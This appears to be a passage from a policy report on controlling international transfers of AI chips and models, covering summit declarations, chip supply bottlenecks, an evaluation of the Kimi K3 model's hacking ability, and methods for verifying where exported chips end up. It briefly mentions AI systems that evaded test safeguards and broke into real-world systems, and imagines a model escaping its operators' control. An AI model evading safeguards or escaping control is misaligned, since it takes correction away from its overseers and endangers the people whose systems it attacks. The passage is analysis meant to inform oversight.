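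The United States and China prefer to deal with each other directly. Besides the incident channel they agreed on in September, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that competition would not affect this agreement. But the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chips and remote access only days earlier, and the summit did not settle that dispute. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two countries can apparently agree on limits that each applies to its own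 forces, but letting an outside body decide about chips would be a much bigger concession.

The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on November 9, is the most detailed of the autumn's declarations. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI are on both lists. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or any of the companies that dominate the supply of AI chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC.

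The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a public collection of test methods and results. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and consider whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch text lists verification among its urgent aims, but the word is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian text.

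A clearinghouse could grow out of the Paris Call's part on sharing information, although the incidents it covers are failures and attacks rather than exports. The call contains no rule on transfers and no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call has no means of enforcement. That is true, and the lack of enforcement is probably also why so many competing companies could sign on the same day.

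On November 23, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for something more formal. He called on member states to develop within the next year a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP story. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for the overseers. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies building AI systems must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

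Guterres has little time to pursue this because he leaves office at the end of December. When he spoke, UN member states had not chosen his successor. AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Guterres did not ask for a licensing body, so even if he got everything he asked for within a year, states would still decide on exports themselves.

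Participants at the summit also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is closer to a clearinghouse, because someone would have to find the chips, negotiate with suppliers and divide the computing time among users. The United States would still have to license many of the exports, but it would not have to accept anyone else's refusal, so this is much easier to agree to than an international licence.

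### Would a crisis change this?

Some researchers think governments will agree to strong controls only after something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that better summits cannot solve the problem because the main players want different things. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Countries in between care more about access to AI than about strict rules, and most regulators lack the staff and computers to test a leading model themselves.

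China's objection, as the paper describes it, is weaker against a body that licenses chip sales, because that body would not need to see any model weights. The American objection is just as strong against such a body.

A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction worse for states than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind events such as a financial collapse caused by AI systems, autonomous weapons that attack the wrong target, or a model that escapes its operators' control. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and states that normally block agreements would find it harder to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter international standards for banks.

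The international responses to Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis support a clearinghouse better than a licensing body. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted conventions on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and on providing help after one. Neither convention let an international agency decide who could build a reactor. After the financial crisis, governments agreed on how much capital banks should hold, but national regulators still license the banks.

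The failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War is also a bad sign, though the paper does not discuss it. The bombing of Hiroshima was as clear a warning as there has been about any technology, and American officials proposed international control within a year. The United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree, because each thought the other's terms would leave it weaker. People want protection after a shock, but a government may decide that its own controls protect it best, as Washington did with Anthropic's models in June.

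The year's smaller shocks helped bring about declarations and a channel between Washington and Beijing, but no government gave up a licensing decision. The leaders who signed the September call mentioned these incidents, in which AI systems had evaded test safeguards and broken into real-world systems. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that none of the incidents was bad enough, and they may be right. But that reply makes their theory hard to test, because any crisis that produces no agreement can be called too small.

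Their argument for preparation is more useful. They find that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring, and that the chance to act passes quickly as attention moves elsewhere. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving national AI security institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up private channels between rival governments. For transfers, this could mean agreeing now on the format of an export notice and the definition of a dangerous buyer, so that diplomats don't have to work them out during a crisis.

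Much would depend on whom governments blamed. The Council could set up its Iraq committee in four days because everyone knew which country had invaded Kuwait. If a terrorist group used smuggled chips to cause a disaster, the United States and China would have a common enemy and a good reason to check buyers together. If the disaster came from a Chinese open-weight model, Washington would more likely form something like CoCom with its allies, aimed at China. And if an American company lost control of its model, other countries would want limits on what happens inside the United States, which export licences could not provide.

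## Whether supply is concentrated enough to control

Refusing a transfer works only if the buyer cannot get the same thing from another supplier. Every design that forbids transfers therefore depends on a bottleneck, a step in the supply of advanced AI that so few firms or states can perform that controlling it controls the rest. The chip industry has several bottlenecks, but a model has none once anyone can download it.

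### The steps in making an AI chip

Nvidia and a few other companies, most of them American, design AI chips but own no chip factories. Most designers pay a foundry, or contract chipmaker, to make their chips. The foundry prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory with thousands of tiny wires.

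| Step | Main firms | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | United States; Huawei in China | Nvidia 80 to 90 percent |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | All sales of extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 72.5, 5.9 and 5.4 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States | 50, 33 and 18 percent |
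| Packaging | TSMC, with JCET, Tongfu and Huatian strong in ordinary packaging | Taiwan, China | TSMC leads for AI chips |

The fabrication and memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) use figures from the market researcher TrendForce. Those figures cover all contract chipmaking, including simple chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chipmaking. Nvidia's share comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, and may be too high now that Google and Amazon design many of their own chips.

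The memory shares are Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026), and they are changing fast. SK hynix had 64 percent a year earlier. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion, according to the Korean-language *Samsung Expected to Overtake SK hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026). This rivalry hardly matters for export control, because both companies answer to the South Korean government.

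Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. If every manufacturer independently had a 95 percent chance of refusing a suspicious buyer (an illustrative figure), three manufacturers would all refuse 86 percent of the time, but 59 would all refuse only 5 percent of the time. Making a chip also requires every step, so a buyer who finds a willing chip designer could still find no one willing to supply memory.

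The number of sellers shows who would have to cooperate, but not how soon a refused country could make the product itself. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together stop nearly all trade in the best AI chips without China's cooperation. They already work closely together, so they don't need a neutral body to coordinate them, but any one of them could spoil an agreement by leaving it.

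Export controls on chipmaking equipment still have gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that stacking chips involves etching tiny vertical channels through the silicon. US controls cover the etching machines made by America's Lam Research but not those made by its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron.

### China's own chips and machines

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an Nvidia H100. Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent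 at the most favourable end of the estimate.

Huawei's main problem is memory. About 750,000 of its 2026 chips use slower memory, about 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese firms began the stockpile by buying roughly 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If an international body debated a new control for a year, buyers would have much longer to stock up.

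If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Forecasts for later years are much less certain. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

Chinese lithography is further behind. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it exposes each wafer several times with older machines, which is slow and costly. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors in a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030 and doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before then. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's advanced production would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough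 for millions of Huawei processors a month.

Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit through packaging, by stacking layers of processor circuits. The first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans something similar with denser circuits. US controls don't cover most of the bonding machines used for this work. At Besi, a leading maker of them, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Controls on lithography have apparently pushed Chinese investment towards packaging.

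They have also brought customers to Huawei. The company expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Huawei's 2026 output, at four percent of Nvidia's, is nearly negligible in a race to train the best model, but it is still a lot of computing power. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in a week. At that rate, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would take just under two weeks to perform 10^26, the amount at which the US diffusion framework would have controlled a model's weights. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's software is immature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with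 Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. But this is an engineering problem that Chinese companies have strong reasons to solve.

### Falling computing needs, and how long a lead lasts

Longterm Wiki reports an estimate that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use.

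Suppose a leader trains a model with 25 times as much computing power as a follower has. If the computing power needed to match that model halves every eight months, the follower can match it after log₂(25), or about 4.6, halvings. By this simple estimate, the lead lasts about 37 months.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
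| 10 times (illustrative) | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 25 times (sourced) | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 1,000 times (illustrative) | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

The halving times are sourced. The factor of 25 is roughly Epoch AI's ratio of Nvidia's 2026 output to Huawei's. Using it for the gap between an American developer and a Chinese one limited to Huawei's chips is an assumption.

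The table also assumes that the follower's computing power stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the follower's computing power grew at that rate (an illustrative assumption), the three-year wait would shrink to about 20 months.

These delays are how long a follower must wait to reach a fixed ability. The leader can use the same better methods, so it will have moved on by the time the follower arrives. A bottleneck can therefore be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. If a government instead fears a particular ability, such as help with making a virus, the bottleneck only gives it time to prepare.

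### Open weights and the Kimi K3 assessment

Published models can shorten the wait much further, because someone else has already paid for the training. The best-documented case is Kimi K3, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results.

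The testers used two exercises. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack in stages, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker likes. The other exercise is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. A model could process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt.

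| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
| Steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The 76 percent figure is from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

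They rightly call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their overall rating of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

A more important caveat for export control is that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they did not test what ordinary customers can buy. For a criminal choosing between a public American model that refuses to attack and Kimi K3, which doesn't, the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores. But the open models still lacked the most dangerous skill in the test, which was running any code they chose on the target. A control on closed models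 could have kept that skill from some attackers in July 2026.

It may not do so for long. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that two other Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests cover only cyber skills, and AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

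The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Some of that difference is probably profit margin rather than technical progress.

A lag of four to seven months is hard to reconcile with the three years in the table. Under the same formula, it implies a computing advantage of 1.4 to 1.8 times, not 25. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers are not limited to Chinese chips. Epoch AI notes that they still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. They also learn from published research and, in some cases, from American models.

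### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's computing power without owning any of it. The cost can be small. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. A follower who spread the questions over a thousand accounts would send a thousand from each, which would look much like ordinary business use.

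The follower still needs a capable model to start from, so distillation reduces the demand for chips but doesn't eliminate it. Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so far at exploiting software flaws. The explanation is plausible because a copied model learns only from the answers its developer can collect, and safeguards on American models block many answers about attacks. But it is impossible to tell from the test scores alone how Moonshot trained the model.

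A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic partly did when it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but doing so gives up most of the income from that model. A licensing body that controlled only chips would not prevent distillation. To do that, it would have to regulate who may use running models and how much.

### Which bottleneck matters?

People who disagree about whether supply is concentrated enough to control are often talking about different things. Training the most capable model, running models for millions of people, and obtaining any model with a particular ability require different amounts of computing power.

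Training the most capable models is the most concentrated part of the supply. It takes the most chips, and if costs keep growing as fast as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, a country that could afford to train a leading model in 2026 might not be able to in 2028. The few leading developers are much closer to each other than to the rest. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others were free to continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

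The capacity to run models at scale is also concentrated, but more among cloud companies than AI developers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also finds that the top AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Open weights do not relieve the shortage of computing power, since a free model still needs chips to serve every user.

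Huawei's chips are somewhat more competitive for running models than for training them, because how fast a model runs often depends on how quickly memory can deliver data rather than on how quickly the chip can do arithmetic. If Huawei's new 950DT chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. But Huawei still can't make many 950DTs.

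Once someone publishes a model with a given ability, obtaining that ability is barely a bottleneck. Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, and Nvidia's 2026 output would be enough for about 92,000 installations of that size. TechInformed reports that the model's weights came with a custom licence, but this restrains only people who mind breaking it. Border officials looking for shipments of thousands of chips would not notice an order for 64.

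### What each view needs to be true

The argument for leaving the decision to supplier states holds only if friendly countries keep control of the scarce steps in production and buyers have no good alternative. For chips, both conditions hold in 2026 and probably will until about 2030. Chinese factories can barely meet demand at home, so if Washington blocks a sale to a data centre in Brazil, the data centre cannot simply order 20,000 equivalent chips from Huawei. The argument is much weaker for models, because American officials have no power to deny anyone the Chinese model Kimi K3.

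An international licensing agency would need the same bottleneck to last longer, because governments would first have to build the agency. Suppose they began in 2027 and took five years, which would be quick by the standards of nuclear governance. If the computing power needed for a given AI ability halved every eight months, the amount needed for any ability that existed in 2027 would fall about 180-fold before the agency opened. Huawei might also be making chips by the million by then, in which case China would have to join as a supplier as well as a buyer seeking better access.

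Belfield accepts that the case for the agency and the Secure Chips Agreement would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly or developers could spread a training run over many distant sites. Scher and colleagues warn that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed.

A clearinghouse depends least on concentrated supply. Having few suppliers would make its register easier to keep, because their reports would cover most of the trade. But it can promise continued supply only if there are several suppliers, so that a customer who loses one can turn to another. Switching is realistic for models, since an open model can fill in within days, but much less realistic for advanced chips, because a guarantee can't create an alternative to TSMC.

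The case against international control depends on restrictions leaking so badly that they are not worth imposing. Published models support that case, as the encryption controls did, but advanced chips do not. Opponents also warn that a controlling body could abuse its power. This warning is stronger when supply is concentrated, because a buyer can escape a bad decision only by finding another seller. A more concentrated chip supply would therefore make controls more effective, but also more dangerous if abused.

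The evidence therefore suggests that the supplier states can control chips for the rest of this decade, but that models already public cannot be controlled. A licensing agency could control large shipments of chips and the machines that make them, which is a narrower job than most of its supporters have in mind. Governments would have to set it up while the four states are still the only suppliers.

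## Whether transfers can be verified

Supplier states can attach conditions to a shipment of chips, but someone then has to check whether the buyer keeps them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thinks BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. An international body would start with the same problem, though it could probably solve much of it for chips within a year or two. Rented computing power is harder to check, and copied model weights are harder still.

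### Ten ways to check on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten methods that the United States could introduce in about a year. They rate each one by how reliably it would catch state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers who sell to forbidden destinations. Their ratings are judgements, not test results. They discuss cost but do not rate it, so the last column summarises their comments.

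| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Not invasive | Software can do much of the reading |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, mostly labour |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Lower than a visit |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit, with no cameras to install |
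| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit, but embassies need storage and trained staff |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for the software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | High by hand, lower with screening software |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Auditors' time and exporters' paperwork |
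| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Not invasive | Modest if limited to large customers |
| Audits of computing power sold | Medium | Relatively invasive | Record-keeping by cloud companies |

In a document check, an auditor picks some chips at random and follows their invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts from the factory to the data centre. The trail is often long because Nvidia sells to server makers and a few large distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. A forged receipt anywhere along the way can defeat the check. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think it is most useful for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited buyers.

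Before a sale, the exporter would check the customer by using software that searches company registers to identify the buyer's real owners and directors, then comparing them with government lists of restricted parties. An auditor could later confirm that the exporter did this and did not deliberately avoid asking awkward questions. The exporter could also compare the order with the buyer's business, but this is a cruder test. It would catch a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips but miss a front company that calls itself a cloud provider.

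Inspectors who visit a data centre compare serial numbers with the export records. They should also switch the equipment on, because smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. Inspecting by video avoids the trip but is easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. Inspectors can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code issued during the call.

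BIS could check chips without visiting the data centre by making random return requests. It would name a few chips by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy or trade office. This need not disrupt the data centre much, since staff already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

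Researchers disagree about how well return requests work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks passed all four tests. Mail-in inspections failed on security, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective. CSET's caution seems right if embassy staff only read the serial number, since a cheat can move a label to another chip. The higher rating is easier to defend if staff power up the chip and verify its identity cryptographically. Even then, a cheat could fly a chip back from a neighbouring country within 48 hours.

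BIS cannot do all of this itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They propose that exporters and accredited auditors do most of the work, with cheap checks running continuously and visits reserved for suspicious cases. An international body would probably have to work the same way.

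### Measuring distance by signal delay

In a delay check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from using a recorded reply. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server.

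If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled both ways in that time, so the chip can be at most 200 × *t* ÷ 2, or 100 × *t*, kilometres away.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the licence is for a data centre in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. The chip replies in 3 milliseconds, so it is within 300 kilometres. A chip on Hainan, in southern China, would be roughly 2,000 kilometres away and would take at least 20 milliseconds to reply, so this chip is not in China. The check can't show whether it is in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, because all three have territory within 300 kilometres.

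If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, its fastest possible reply would take 26 milliseconds. But a chip still in Johor could also take that long if the network were congested, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate further. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, which is the one least affected by congestion. The method can therefore prove much more easily that a chip is outside a forbidden country than that it is inside one.

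Timing checks leave little room for error near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 1.5 milliseconds, including the time to sign the reply, to show it was not in China. The limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond also assumes ordinary fibre. Signals travel about 50% faster through air and some newer cables, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond. In the Johor example, that extends the radius to 450 kilometres, which still falls far short of China.

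Avellar and Grunewald note that an owner can hide a chip's location by sending signals on a roundabout route, or use unusually fast lines to mislead a verifier who assumes normal internet speeds. They add that an attacker who controls the trusted server can falsify the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats extraction of the secret key as the greater concern, because anyone who has the key can make another device answer in the chip's place. A chip also cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the method misses chips diverted before installation.

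Even so, delay checks compare well with the alternatives. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds them less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. The highest estimate for running the servers is $12.5 million a year, or about $2 for each chip that Nvidia will make in 2026. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. CSET would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

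Knowing a chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or a training project run by an intermediary with ties to China. Delay checks can show that a buyer has kept a promise not to move chips, but checking a promise about customers requires other evidence.

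### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the tool could indicate which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia's method estimates location from delays in communication with the company's servers.

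Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence software to help detect and prevent smuggling. He acknowledged in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia introduced the software as optional, and a smuggler would not choose to install it.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". The department would choose the mechanism, which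 could be outside the chip. Options include statements by the company, regular audits of the data centre and location signals sent by the chip.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, rightly points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which does not mean random. An owner who knows the date of a visit has time to rearrange the evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond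 to requests for comment. Foster's account is still believable because Nvidia has since built and deployed similar technology.

The Chip Security Act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Congress was moving to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, and in November the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills. As of December 4, they had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every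 year for more than half a century, so the Act seems likely to become law, but the details could still change.

### A chip registry and random checks

Inspectors can tell that a chip is missing only if they know it should be there. A chip registry would give them a list of the chips to expect. The designer would enter each chip's serial number and the information needed to recognise its signature. The seller would then add the buyer and destination, and the buyer would confirm delivery. Every later sale, move, repair or disposal would need another entry. If a seller reported a shipment that no buyer confirmed, the registry's staff would have a reason to investigate.

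A registry also helps staff notice when a chip stops responding to delay checks. If the chip is listed as installed in Johor, for example, they can ask why it stopped. Without the registry, they might not know that the chip existed.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run such a registry, ideally covering both US exports and re-exports from third countries. They doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. The registry would also lack chips sold before it opened, unless their owners came forward, and Huawei's chips, unless China joined.

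The entries are only claims, but a body can test them without checking every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 20,000 chips, but 1,000 of them, or 5 percent, are missing. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random. Each chip has a 95 percent chance of being present, so the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. The inspector will find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

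The number of chips an inspector must check depends mainly on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. To have about a 95 percent chance of finding a gap, the inspector must check about 300 chips if 1 percent are missing, and about 2,800 if 20 out of 20,000 are missing. Repeated visits help if the chips stay missing. Four visits in a year, each checking 60 newly chosen chips, would expose a 1 percent loss about 91 percent of the time.

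These figures assume that the registry is complete, that the owner can neither predict which chips will be checked nor bring missing ones back in time, and that the inspector recognises every fake. If the owner fills the gaps with dummies and the inspector spots only half of them, the chance of discovery with 60 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent.

A chip can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as repair. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year. If each repair took two weeks, three or four chips would be away at any time, and a sample of 60 would include one of them about 1 percent of the time. The inspector should check the repair records and count more chips before accusing anyone.

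Random checks work only at declared sites. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Tracking chips offers some protection against this, because inspectors can start from the factory's production records and ask where every chip went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends chip tracking for this reason, and because hidden data centres may be difficult to find. The approach would fail if a government could make enough chips in a factory that inspectors did not know about.

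### Rented computing power

When someone rents chips abroad, the hardware stays where it should be, so a registry and location checks show nothing wrong. The evidence is in the provider's records, from which an auditor can estimate how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time in seconds.

For example, a customer might rent 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days and use half of their capacity. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the total is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to need a national licence under the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch. If the customer instead rented 200 chips from each of five companies, each company would record only about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is below the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that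 cloud companies share warning signs about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible and notes that it could become a licensing system. It would apply at first only to large training runs. A developer could avoid it by renting chips in a country that had not joined, so most countries with large data centres would need to join.

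Totals of computing power can also miss dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying ones, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an unusually large amount.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how a data centre could prove that it had not trained a forbidden model. The owner would record every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs to check the records. The owner would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden training run.

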